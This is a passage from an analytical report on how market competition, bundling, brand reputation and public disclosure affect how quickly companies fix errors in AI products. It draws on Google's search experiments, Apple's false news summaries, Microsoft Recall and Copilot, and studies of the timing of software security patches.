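One part of the experiment tested the effect of search quality directly. For half of the Google users offered $10, the researchers' extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on every Bing page, moving the best links to the bottom. The reordering took a fraction of a second, and the researchers didn't tell users about it. This analysis covers the 646 people who accepted the money, whether they saw reversed or normal results.

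People seemed to notice that the reversed results were worse. Before and after the trial, they rated the two search engines on a scale from −2 ("Google is a lot better") to 2 ("Bing is a lot better"). The overall rating moved towards Bing by 0.54 points among people who saw Bing's normal pages, but by only about 0.16 among those who saw reversed results. The rating for the relevance of links rose by 0.26 points with normal pages and fell by about 0.14 with reversed ones. Allcott and colleagues infer that Google users had expected Bing's links to be almost as bad as the reversed ones.

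When search results were in their normal order, people clicked on the top link in 23.7% of searches. Reversing the order cut this by 15.3 percentage points. Clicks on all ordinary results fell by 7.5 points from 34.3%, while clicks on advertisements rose from 1.7% to about 3.6%, presumably because the advertisements were now more useful than the links beneath them.

If worse results also pushed users towards advertisements in Google's own experiment, the extra clicks would have offset some of the revenue Google lost when people searched less. The fall of 0.66% to 0.99% would then understate how much people minded.

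Despite the lower ratings, few people seem to have left Bing over its reversed results. Bing's market share was 3.4 percentage points lower with reversed results than with normal ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (standard error 2.9). Allcott and colleagues conclude that search quality has at most a moderate effect on demand, but note that the true reduction could be as large as 9 points. Since about a third of the people who switched for $10 stayed with Bing, a 3.4-point fall would mean losing about a tenth of those who would otherwise have stayed, and a 9-point fall about a quarter. Either loss would be a disaster for Google if it happened to Search. The experiment was far too small to detect the changes of a fraction of a percent that determine whether a fix is profitable for a product with a billion users.

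The researchers also degraded Bing during a paid trial, rather than the search engine participants normally used. It's hard to say which way this biases the result. Participants knew they were evaluating a product and had to choose again afterwards, so they may have reacted more strongly than someone who searches out of habit. But they also expected little of Bing. A Google user whose familiar results suddenly got worse would have a better basis for comparison and might be angrier.

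### Choice screens

Regulators have tried to make leaving a default easier by requiring a choice screen, where people pick a search engine when they set up a device or browser. In Europe, Google added one to new Android phones after losing an antitrust case. It reduced Google's market share by less than 2 percentage points, according to a summary that Allcott and colleagues wrote for ProMarket. Their model predicts a similarly small effect in the United States, with Bing gaining 1.3 points if Chrome showed a choice screen to new users.

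A choice screen at setup doesn't let users respond to a later decline in quality, because they choose before they have seen the product get worse and often before they have tried the others. Allcott and colleagues suggest making Bing the default first and showing the choice screen some time later. In their model, this lowers Google's market share by 15 percentage points and leaves consumers about as well off as before. If browsers made Bing the default and never showed the choice screen, Bing's share would rise by 39 points, but consumers would lose the equivalent of $73 each per year because many would be stuck with a search engine they disliked.

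Hovenkamp (2024) argues in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* that a dominant platform discourages weaker rivals from investing when it is the default for a large share of users, but that a narrower default can encourage investment, especially when it belongs to a weaker rival. Bing seems to be an example. Microsoft invested heavily in it while it was the default on Windows, and by the time of the trial it was about as good as Google on desktop computers. Removing every default might therefore also remove some of the pressure on Google to improve.

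### Google's responses to rivals

The opinion that describes the 2020 experiment also describes Google making Search faster because Bing was ahead. In 2017 Google compared its speed with Bing's. For certain popular searches, Google's results page took more than three seconds to load in a quarter of cases. Bing's first result arrived sooner in 98% of cases, and Bing was about 300 milliseconds faster. Google responded with Project Folly, a set of policies and processes to reduce the delay, and the District Court found that it succeeded.

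Google did not need to lose many users before it acted, since Bing had only about 6% of American searches by 2020. Google regularly has human raters compare its results with Bing's. These comparisons can reveal weaknesses that users haven't complained about, so they partly substitute for exit and voice. They work best for things that are easy to measure. A computer can time millions of searches to the millisecond, but a rater has to know or look up the right drug dose to spot a plausible error in an AI answer.

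The other example is Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Google sped up its work on Bard and began a public pilot one day before Microsoft announced a version of Bing that used the technology behind ChatGPT. The court called the addition of generative AI perhaps the clearest case of competition improving search. Bard is weaker evidence about error correction than Project Folly is, because a company rushing to release a product before a rival has less time to find its mistakes.

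The court, which barred exclusivity in Google's default contracts in 2025, also rejected the government's argument that those contracts had reduced Google's incentive to innovate. It found that Google had "not sat still", and that even a monopolist has reason to invest in its product to keep rivals away. People cite the 2020 experiment as proof that Google can neglect quality, but this finding suggests that it did not do so.

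### Whether chatbots have made leaving easier

When Google ran its experiment, an unhappy user's main alternative was another search engine. By 2026, people could also ask a chatbot. ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users by June, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026).

In November 2026, Adam Fry of OpenAI said that ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" was roughly one-fifth of Google's (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI counts every question that sends ChatGPT to the web, and *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) notes that traffic data give a different picture. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026) adds that the comparison lacks a baseline and does not fit well with Alphabet's earnings. The exact fraction is doubtful, but ChatGPT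 is clearly a serious alternative for looking things up, on a scale that Bing never reached on phones.

The web-traffic company Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*), but they may use it less. A research paper covered in *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search* (Southern, 2026) linked wider access to ChatGPT's search function to a 9% fall in traditional searching.

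This kind of partial exit is easier than changing a default. Someone who distrusts AI Overviews on medical matters can ask ChatGPT about a child's fever and still use Google to find a plumber. People who already use both products also know what the alternative is like, which removes an obstacle that Allcott and colleagues found with Bing. To that extent, chatbots have increased the pressure on Google to get its AI answers right.

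How much Google loses depends on which searches people move to ChatGPT. Google earns money when people click on advertisements, so losing a search for a plumber reduces its revenue more than losing a question about the boiling point of ethanol. If people mainly ask ChatGPT questions unrelated to buying anything, Google could lose a noticeable share of its searches but little of its revenue. That might explain why Alphabet's earnings and OpenAI's claims seem to conflict.

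None of these figures show why people left. People may use ChatGPT because it can hold a conversation or turn an answer into an email, without ever having noticed a mistake in Google's answers. A fall in searches puts pressure on Google to improve its AI, but Google won't spend money on accuracy if it believes people want a better conversation.

### Preinstalled assistants that people ignore

A company can put an assistant on a device without getting people to use it. Microsoft's Copilot products had only 150 million monthly users in October 2025, despite their place in Windows and Microsoft 365. ChatGPT, which most people have to seek out, had more than six times as many by June 2026, and the eight months between those dates can hardly explain the whole gap. Bing had the same problem on Windows long before. Google's search box on the home screen of Android phones did much better, probably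 because people already wanted to use Google. The District Court found that about half of all search revenue on Android devices in 2019 came through that search box.

Preinstallation therefore gives an assistant like Copilot only limited protection. If it answers badly, people can stop opening it, and Microsoft will see the number of users fall. Gemini's growth is harder to interpret. Hale reports that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below 50% for the first time as more people chose Gemini, but some of them may have started using Gemini because it was already on their phone.

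AI Overviews don't have to win people over in the same way. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of American adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Like Google's user figures, this counts people who were shown a summary, so it may not fall if the summaries get worse. Google can look for subtler signs, such as whether people search again or click a link to check the answer. But someone who believes a wrong answer may do neither, and then Google can't distinguish them in its data from someone who got a right answer.

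Allcott and colleagues' method could help separate these cases. Researchers could randomly vary the quality of the AI summaries that one group sees on Google, do the same for another group using a chatbot they chose themselves, and follow both groups for a year. They couldn't ethically give anyone false medical advice, so they would have to use harmless mistakes, such as wrong release dates for films. People would probably care less about those than about a wrong dose, but they would also notice them much more easily.

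## How one bad feature affects the reputation of its host product

A bad AI feature can cost the company that makes it money even if nobody stops using the host product. Someone whose iPhone shows a false news headline may keep the phone but decide against buying an Apple Watch. Losses like this make up B, the brand damage in the earlier formula. A large B would support the view that bundling increases the pressure to fix errors.

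### A brand as a pledge

Umbrella branding is the practice of selling several products under one name. *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (Wernerfelt, 1988) models a company that puts an established product's name on a new one, whose quality buyers can judge only by using it. If the new product is bad, buyers may conclude that the old one is bad too, so the company risks the old product's reputation by sharing its name. Buyers can trust the name if the company would lose enough by putting it on a bad product.

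In Wernerfelt's model the company can't change how good its products are. Hakenes and Peitz (2004), in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, let it choose, which is closer to a decision about fixing errors. Their company sells two products for two periods. Making one of them well costs c, and buyers will pay v for a good one in each period. After the first period, buyers have a chance δ of detecting a bad product. If the two products have different names, making one well pays when

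c < δ × v

because δ × v is the income the company expects to lose by making it badly. If they share a name, buyers who detect one bad product stop buying both. A company that makes both badly then keeps its second-period income only if buyers detect neither, so good quality pays when

c < δ × (2 − δ) × v

Suppose v is $100 and c is $15. With separate names, the company makes good products only if buyers have at least a 15% chance of detecting a bad one. With a shared name, a chance of about 8% is enough. The shared name therefore improves quality when the chance of detection is between about 8% and 15%. Above that range the company makes good products with or without a shared name, and below it the company makes bad ones either way. The chance of detecting AI errors that look plausible may well be below that range.

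*Optimal Brand Umbrella Size* (Cabral, 2007) considers products that, like AI, sometimes fail even when the company has tried hard. Customers may lose trust in the whole brand after any failure, which makes it riskier for the company to neglect its products. If a neglected product still works 90% of the time, the chance that customers catch the neglect rises from 10% with one neglected product to 19% with two. Customers may instead forgive one failure and lose trust only if both products fail together, which can still be enough to deter neglect by a company that cares a lot about future sales.

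Sharing a brand name across products would be dangerous for an AI company if customers abandoned them all after one error. As Cabral (2009) writes in *Umbrella branding with imperfect observability and moral hazard*, one bad signal may "kill two revenue streams". Customers who gave up Windows at Copilot's first mistake would be punishing Microsoft partly for bad luck. Most people are presumably more forgiving as long as Windows works, but this also means that any one error puts less of Microsoft's reputation at stake.

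Rasmusen argues in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* that a company in a competitive market can't pledge one product's profits as a guarantee of another's quality, because it already needs the prospect of those profits to keep it from cheating on the first product. A monopolist has profits to spare, so on this argument Google's name should be a better guarantee than a small rival's. But Rasmusen also finds that a monopolist is more tempted to cheat if customers would keep buying a bad version. Google's 2020 experiment suggests that its customers would, at least if the decline in quality were moderate.

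There is evidence that one product's failure can reduce sales of another. Rasmusen cites a study of supermarket scanner data in which, after a grocery brand's new product failed, existing customers bought less of the parent brand. But switching grocery brands is much easier than replacing Windows.

Sharing a brand name can also weaken each party's incentive to maintain quality. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2022) shows that it encourages free-riding by those responsible for only one part of the brand. For example, a franchise owner who saves money on cleaning can hurt the whole chain. Something similar could happen inside a company. A team that wins praise for adding AI to Windows bears only part of the damage if the AI makes people dislike Windows.

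### Noticing, blaming and acting

The pledge works only if people notice an error, blame the right company and can do something about it. Suppose an AI feature gives 10 million people a bad answer in a year. If 5% of them notice, 40% of those blame the company, and 1% of those stop buying its other products, the company loses 2,000 customers. At $20 of profit each, B is $40,000. If everyone noticed, B would be $800,000, still well below the $3 million cost of the fix in the earlier example.

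People may also blame a company less for an algorithm's mistake than for an employee's. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found this in eight experiments. They attributed it to people seeing an algorithm as having less of a mind, and so as less responsible for the harm. People were less forgiving when the algorithm seemed human or used machine learning, and when its task was subjective or interactive. Most of these conditions apply to a chatbot, but fewer apply to an AI that silently shortens notifications, so people may blame a company less for the second AI's errors.

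### Apple's false headlines

Apple's notification summaries show what can happen when people blame the wrong company. The feature, part of Apple's set of AI tools, Apple Intelligence, combines several alerts from an app into one short sentence. Apple released it in the United States in late October 2024 and worldwide in December. Within days of the December release, it showed some iPhone users a false report, under the BBC's name, that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione, accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, was alive and in prison.

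Users had already shared an error in which Apple's AI summarized a New York Times story about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as "Netanyahu arrested". Reilly's *Apple urged to remove new AI feature after falsely summarizing news reports* says users had to opt in to the summaries, but MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* describes them as on by default. Either way, readers had not asked for a rewritten version of any particular headline, and the publishers had no say.

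The BBC complained to Apple in December, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called for the feature's removal. Before Apple replied to the BBC in January, its AI generated false alerts that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, hours before the match began, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. According to LBC's *Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts* (2025), Apple then promised an update that would make clearer when AI had written the text, and pointed out that the feature was optional and still in beta. Clearer labels would not have made the headlines more accurate.

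The offer led to more criticism. According to Classic FM (2025), several news organisations had raised concerns by 14 January, and the National Union of Journalists wanted Apple to withdraw the feature. Days later, about a month after the BBC's complaint, Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn by a company that often doesn't respond to criticism.

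The false headlines appeared next to the BBC's logo, so the BBC's reputation suffered first. Apple had in effect backed them with the BBC's reputation instead of its own. A later survey by the BBC and Ipsos, *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), suggests that this kind of damage is real. It asked 2,000 British adults who was at fault for an error in an AI news summary. The AI technology got 20% of the blame and its provider 18%, but the news organisation named in the summary still got 13%. In focus groups, people tended to blame the AI for a wrong date, but shifted towards blaming the named source when an error changed a story's meaning. In a separate report, the BBC and the EBU (an association of public broadcasters) say that 42% of adults would trust the original source less after such an error.

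The BBC has a stake in these findings, and people often say they will lose trust and then carry on as before. The survey covered assistants such as ChatGPT, not phone alerts, but people would probably blame the BBC even more for an alert that seems to come from its own app.

Apple's error was corrected partly because its summaries appeared under the BBC's name. The BBC could compare each summary with the headline it had written, had its own reputation to protect, and could tell millions of people what had gone wrong. An ordinary user who read a garbled summary of a friend's message had none of these advantages. Apple kept the summaries for other apps and only put them in italics.

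### The terms of the summaries' return

Apple brought back news summaries in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system, in July 2025, and released them to the public that September. Users now choose whether to turn them on for news apps. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* notes that only the news category has a warning, shown in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Each news summary is also labeled "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and users see a one-time prompt to confirm that they want to continue, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) adds that users can report bad summaries to Apple.

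The label helps the BBC, because readers can see that the BBC didn't write the summary. But it doesn't make the summary more accurate, and a reader who has to open the article to check it gains little from it. Reporters Without Borders had asked Apple not to bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of a false headline. Apple didn't make that guarantee, which no developer of language models can give.

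Apple seems to have improved the AI as well. About a month after the public release, 9to5Mac wrote that the summaries seemed to have improved, though Apple had said little about what it had changed. This is only an impression, and a month without a scandal could also mean that fewer people had turned the feature on or that the new labels had made errors less newsworthy. To show a general fix, Apple would have to run the old and new versions on the same few thousand groups of alerts and count the false statements each version produced.

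A later test found that Apple's summary model also makes unfounded assumptions about people. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) gave the model 900 ambiguous descriptions of social situations. In 15% of cases it invented an association between a person and something in the text, and 72% of those inventions followed a stereotype. A Google model a third of the size invented associations in 6% of cases. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial gender biases* points out that the test used deliberately ambiguous text and ran through developer tools, so these are not error rates for everyday alerts. But Google's lower rate with a smaller model suggests that Apple could reduce such errors. Publishers have little reason to campaign about them, since they could appear in a summary of anyone's messages.

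### Microsoft Recall

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for its new Copilot+ PCs. Recall regularly saves screenshots and uses AI to make them searchable, so a user can find a recipe they saw last week without remembering where they saw it. The screenshots may also show bank statements or private messages.

Microsoft stressed that the pictures were encrypted and never left the computer. Security researchers answered that criminals often get into people's computers, and they wrote software to demonstrate the risk. One program, Total Recall, extracted and displayed the saved data. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, found a way to steal the pictures automatically. The Record's *Microsoft shelves Recall feature release after security uproar* also quotes Senator Ron Wyden, who accused Microsoft of building "spyware into Windows, turned on by default".

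On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless users turned it on. The pictures it took would stay encrypted until users proved their identity with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system. On 13 June Microsoft withdrew Recall from the launch planned for 18 June and limited it to volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) gave the reason as a commitment to a "trusted, secure and robust experience".

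Fear for the brand can explain why Microsoft withdrew Recall, but customers leaving can't, because nobody had yet bought a computer with Recall on it. Microsoft was already under pressure after a government inquiry into several hacks, and its president, Brad Smith, was testifying before Congress on the day it withdrew the feature. Customers who might have forgiven one security failure could have taken another as proof that Windows was unsafe, much as Cabral's lenient customers lose trust only after two failures at once.

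Although Microsoft didn't charge separately for Recall, withdrawing it took away a reason the company had given people to buy the new computers, which went on sale five days later.

Microsoft released the redesigned Recall to Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, still off by default. By then it had added a filter meant to skip passwords and card numbers. When Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tested a preview in December 2024, the filter worked on two online shops' payment pages but missed a card number typed into Notepad. Encryption makes the screenshots harder to steal whatever they show, but the filter has to recognise what is sensitive, and it makes mistakes like any other AI.

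### Copilot in Windows 11

Complaints about Copilot in Windows 11 were mostly that there was too much of it. In November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", meaning one in which AI carries out tasks for the user. Many users replied that they would rather have a faster, more reliable Windows. Microsoft then reportedly postponed AI features planned for File Explorer and the settings app. On 20 March 2026 Davuluri promised fewer "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad, as ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* reported.

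An entry point is a button or menu item that opens Copilot. Removing one from Notepad makes Notepad tidier, but anyone who opens Copilot another way gets the same answers as before.

Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), a progress report from 31 July, says little about AI. Only one of its 13 items covers the subject, saying that Microsoft had been simplifying AI throughout Windows, starting with its built-in apps. The report doesn't say how many buttons Microsoft removed or mention the accuracy of Copilot's answers. Most of it is about matters such as the taskbar, printers and memory. Many of the changes had so far reached only volunteer testers, and Microsoft planned to start releasing them more widely in the autumn. Its four new priorities for the rest of the year were setup, memory use, family controls and voice, none of which is about AI errors.

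Complaints best explain the timing of this retreat, which came four months after the reaction to Davuluri's post. Microsoft also presented its whole quality programme as a response to feedback. Low use may explain which buttons it gave up. Microsoft can see how often people click each button, and may have found it easy to give up the ones they ignored. Few people probably needed an AI assistant to crop a screenshot, and Copilot had modest user numbers for something that came with Windows.

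Cost is a less convincing explanation. Keeping a button that nobody presses costs almost nothing, because the expense comes from producing AI answers. If Microsoft had mainly wanted to save on computing, limiting its heaviest users would have worked better.

Some evidence supports the idea that Microsoft feared losing customers. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that the company was doing "foundational work to win back fans" of Windows, Xbox, Bing and Edge. His remark suggests concern about the brand, but it doesn't show that people had left Windows, or that any who left did so because of Copilot. The evidence best fits Microsoft removing the buttons because of both complaints and low use. Figures for each button's use before March 2026 would help show which reason mattered more. If Microsoft removed buttons that people used heavily but complained about, complaints mattered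 more.

### Why these complaints worked

The complainants in the first two cases were organised and could prove what they said. The BBC had its original headlines and Beaumont had working code, so neither Apple nor Microsoft could plausibly call the problem a matter of taste. Microsoft withdrew Recall 24 days after announcing it. It took longer to respond to Windows users, who had less evidence to show because "too much Copilot" is an opinion.

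None of the companies had to give up much revenue either. Apple didn't charge for summaries, and Microsoft could remove a button from Notepad without losing any paid Copilot licences. Google would find it harder to retreat from AI Overviews, which it sees as part of the future of its main business.

These cases are well known partly because the companies backed down, so they can't show how often complaints succeed. They do show how easily a complaint can lead a company to remove an AI feature rather than improve it. When Apple suspended its news summaries, it immediately stopped the accurate ones along with the false ones, and it didn't have to improve the model. A company that cares mainly about its brand may be content with that, because removing the feature prevents further embarrassing errors. Users who found the feature useful would be better off if the company fixed it, but the company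 would then have to pay for the repair and risk another bad headline.

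## What security patches show about competition and repair speed

Outsiders seldom learn when a company first heard about an error in its AI, or when it fixed it. Security flaws in ordinary software are much better documented. The dates when a vendor, the company that makes the software, learned of a flaw and released a patch to fix it often become public. Economists can therefore check whether vendors with many rivals fix known flaws faster than vendors with few.

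### Vendors that share a flaw

Two programs can have the same flaw because their makers used the same piece of code. In 2010, Arora and colleagues used such cases to study how patch times varied with the number of vendors that shared a flaw, counting direct rivals separately from vendors in other markets. Vendors patched faster when they shared a flaw with rivals, and also when they shared it with vendors in other markets.

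Suppose a flaw in shared code for opening images affects two web browsers and a printer. If one browser gets a patch within a week and the other is still unpatched after two months, users can see which company was slower and switch. The printer maker competes with neither browser, but its patch puts pressure on both, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and use it against any browser that still has it.

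*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the study, estimated that competition led vendors to release patches 52 days sooner on average, because customers compare rivals and punish the slow ones. The threat that another vendor would reveal the flaw by patching first led them to release patches about 24 days sooner. The published study supports both effects, but the day counts come from the earlier version and are best treated as rough estimates. Flaws that many vendors share may also attract more attention from the start, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

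Customers can compare AI products in much the same way. If a newspaper puts the same fifty medical questions to five assistants, the maker of the worst one has a reason to improve it. The threat of disclosure is weaker for AI products, because when OpenAI corrects a wrong answer in ChatGPT, it doesn't release a patch that would lead anyone to look for the same mistake in Google's AI Overviews.

The earlier version also found that a vendor with 10% higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner. That supports the view that a large user base strengthens the incentive to repair, and fits the prediction in *Sell First, Fix Later* that vendors in larger markets invest more in patching. If the pattern held for bigger differences, a vendor with twice the sales would patch about 18 days sooner, and a vendor without rivals would need roughly seven times the sales to make up for the missing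 52 days. This crude extrapolation suggests that size can compensate for weak competition only when the difference in size is large.

### Free web browsers

Jo (2017) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about competition in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, which found that web browser makers patched faster when they had fewer rivals. Browsers are free, so their makers can't compete on price. The makers earn money from the searches people make in the browser, either by owning a search engine or by sending users to someone else's.

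Jo's explanation starts with a model in which n companies each choose how secure to make their browser. A share B of all users is loyal and never switches. The other users divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to security, so a browser that is twice as secure as its only rival gets two thirds of them. Each user brings in revenue a, and φ measures how expensive security is. Every company then chooses the security level

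s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

In the model, a monopolist chooses zero security because everyone needs a browser and has no alternative. Security is highest with two companies and falls with each additional competitor, because a small company in a crowded market wins few users by improving. The table shows how much market share a browser gains if it becomes 10% more secure than its otherwise equal rivals.

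| Browsers in the market | Gain if everyone can switch | Gain if half of users never switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 8 | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |

Loyal users weaken the incentive to fix flaws, however many competitors there are. Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of search users persistently ignore their choice of search engine. If the same share of browser users never switched, security in Jo's model would be 19% lower than if everyone could switch. If 90% never switched, it would be 68% lower. Jo infers that a company with a very large loyal following will neglect security. In the model, though, its rivals neglect security just as much, because they can't win those loyal users. The model therefore predicts slow repairs throughout a market with a dominant company, and gives no reason to expect the dominant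 company to be slower than its rivals.

Jo tested these ideas on 586 browser flaws from 2007 to 2016. The flaws came from three programs that look for flaws or pay researchers to find them, and then notify the vendor privately. Vendors took an average of 100 days to release a patch. After accounting for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the software and several other factors, Jo found that vendors patched about 5 days sooner when they had one fewer competitor. The market had between four and eight browsers of significant size during those years, so the difference between the most and least crowded markets is about 20 days.

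Having one fewer competitor lengthened patch times by about 21% for a dominant browser, meaning one with more than 40% of the market, but shortened them by about 7% for other browsers. This difference was statistically significant in only one of the two kinds of regression that Jo ran.

Jo's estimates support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that dominant browsers patch more slowly however many rivals they have. They imply that a browser with over 40% of the market took about twice as long as the others to patch flaws when there were four browsers, but about the same time when there were seven. If the threshold for dominance is 50%, the estimates become 2.4 times as long with four browsers and less than half as long with seven. These large swings suggest the estimates are fragile, which is not surprising because only about 13% of the flaws were in a browser with over 40% of the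 market.

The finding about the number of competitors also rests on less evidence than 586 flaws suggest, because every flaw reported in the same quarter has the same number of competitors, and that number took only five values in ten years. Anything else that changed as browsers left the market, such as the rise of Chrome, could also have affected patch times. The data also leave out flaws that vendors never patched, which would be the worst cases of neglect.

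*The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), the published version, uses data from 2009 to 2018 and similarly concludes that fewer competitors can mean faster patches, but that the benefit weakens when one vendor becomes too dominant.

### Which study fits which product

Both results can be true because the studies measured competition differently. Arora and colleagues studied rivals that had the same flaw at the same time, so customers could compare their responses directly. Jo counted the companies in one market. Four browser makers that watch each other closely may well repair flaws faster than eight that don't.

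Browsers resemble Google Search more than office software does. Browsers and Search are both free and earn money from advertising, directly or indirectly, and people can switch without cancelling a contract. But Google's share of searches is far above 50% and it has few serious rivals among search engines. Jo's estimates suggest slow repairs in that situation, though it is also the one Jo had the least data about. If chatbots now count as competitors to Search, Google's position is closer to that of a large browser with several rivals, and the estimates no longer predict a delay.

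The study by Arora and colleagues covered many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003 and measured size by product sales. That makes it a better guide to Microsoft 365, where a dissatisfied customer means a lost sale. Its findings suggest that repairs will be faster when business customers can compare Copilot with a rival's assistant on the same task and can switch if they prefer the rival.

### Internet Explorer and the browsers people downloaded

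Jo's data also allow a comparison between bundled browsers and others. Internet Explorer came with Windows and Safari came with Apple's computers, but people who wanted Firefox or Chrome on a computer usually had to download it. Internet Explorer had 441 of the 586 flaws. With the other factors held constant, Firefox's patches arrived 24 to 26 days sooner than Internet Explorer's and Chrome's arrived 23 to 31 days sooner, depending on the type of regression. Safari's arrived 10 to 14 days sooner, though the lower figure was not statistically significant.

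The bundled browsers were therefore patched more slowly than the ones people chose, and the companies' sources of revenue may explain why. Mozilla got more than 90% of its income from search royalties, so losing Firefox users threatened that income. Microsoft made its money elsewhere, and someone who switched from Internet Explorer to Firefox could remain a Windows customer.

Factors other than bundling could also explain Microsoft's slower patches. Microsoft normally releases security patches once a month, which by itself could delay a finished patch by about two weeks on average. Other Windows programs relied on parts of Internet Explorer, so Microsoft had more to test before changing them. Jo also found that browsers with an open-source engine, the part that draws web pages, got patches at least 15 days sooner. But Internet Explorer was the only browser in the sample without one, so the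 data can't separate the effects of open code, Microsoft's habits and bundling. The comparison fits the hypothesis that bundling weakens the pressure to repair, but it covers only four browsers, two of them bundled, and is far from proving it.

Microsoft could also release patches quickly when the danger was serious. In 2017 the WannaCry and Petya attacks disabled Windows computers in hospitals, airports and telephone companies. Windows ran on 87% of desktop computers at the time. In March, two months before WannaCry, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that both attacks used, but many victims had not installed it. A company that runs its AI on its own servers does not depend on users to install its fixes.

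Open Web Advocacy, a campaign group, points out that users on most operating systems can also protect themselves by switching to another browser until a patch arrives. Apple has long required browsers on iPhones to use its own engine, so a different browser there usually has the same flaw. Someone who distrusts an AI Overview can likewise use a chatbot for a while, but wrong answers, unlike browser flaws, usually come without a public warning.

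### Publicity and legislation

Vendors also patch a flaw faster once other people know about it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Publishing a flaw without first giving the vendor time to fix it privately brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

Jo's browser study found an even larger effect, about 50 days, for flaws that became public on schedule. That estimate is harder to trust because the programs that supplied the data usually publish a flaw once its patch is out, so a quick patch can cause an early disclosure. Immediate disclosure largely avoids this problem because it happens before the vendor has had time to respond.

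The 2006 study also found that vendors responded faster to flaws reported through CERT/CC, a coordination centre that analyses security flaws and contacts the vendors. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC's good connections and its analysis may explain the difference. Users can report an AI feature's wrong answer with a feedback button, but the company then has to work out for itself whether the complaint is right and how serious the error is.

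Publicity can also encourage people to look for more faults. In *Software vulnerability disclosure and security investment*, Jo compared software in which a critical flaw had just been disclosed with software in which none had. Outside research into the affected software increased significantly. Security firms and individual researchers, who can earn money by finding flaws, responded more than the users and businesses that bore the risk. A widely shared AI mistake may prompt people to try to provoke similar ones, but few of them can expect to be paid for finding errors such as a wrong cooking time.

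Publicizing a security flaw is justified only if the benefits outweigh the help it gives attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a flaw nobody had known about, then gradually declined. Attacks on a secret flaw slowly increased until someone published it, then fell rapidly. Publicizing an AI's error about a drug dose carries no comparable risk, since it warns patients and gives criminals little they can use. So if publicity speeds up AI repairs even half as much as it speeds up patches, the case for immediate publication is stronger for AI errors than for security flaws.

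Vendors also seem to patch faster under legislative pressure. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found this by combining public records of flaws with information from vendors' websites. It also found that vendors prioritized flaws that let attackers read or alter data over flaws that made a system unavailable.

That order of priorities suggests that vendors respond to more than what their users can see, since users notice an unavailable system at once but may never notice that someone has copied their files. Vendors may fear lawsuits or headlines, or simply regard a data leak as worse. Companies could likewise respond to AI errors that users don't notice, provided that someone else finds the errors and the company expects to be harmed by them.

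### Differences between flaws and wrong answers

Attackers impose a deadline for fixing a security flaw. Vendors and researchers may agree on a publication date, but CERT/CC warns in its guide to disclosure that adversaries don't care about the vendor's plans. If the vendor takes another month, criminals may use that month to steal passwords, and the thefts can make the delay public. An AI's false statement about leftover rice does harm without anyone trying to exploit it, and a person who falls ill may never connect the illness with the answer. Whether the assistant is standalone or built into another product, vendors will probably take longer to fix errors of this kind than security flaws.

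Some faults in AI products are ordinary security flaws, such as one that lets an outsider read a company's files through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The evidence from patches applies much more directly to these flaws than to other faults.

Security flaws also have a standard severity score, which runs up to 10. In Jo's data, vendors released patches about 5 days sooner for each extra point, so they seem to deal with the worst flaws first. AI companies could rank their errors in a similar way, but they would have to know what the user did with the answer. For example, a wrong figure for a drug's strength is harmless in a pub quiz but dangerous if a parent uses it to work out a dose for a feverish child.

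The hardest difference to overcome is that AI repairs are harder to check. A researcher who has written a program to exploit a security flaw can run it again after the patch and see whether it still works. Asking an AI the same question again can't confirm that the error is fixed in general, so a record of repair dates would reward companies for fixing only the reported case. A company that blocked the reported question within an hour would have an excellent repair time, even if the cause of the error remained for a year.

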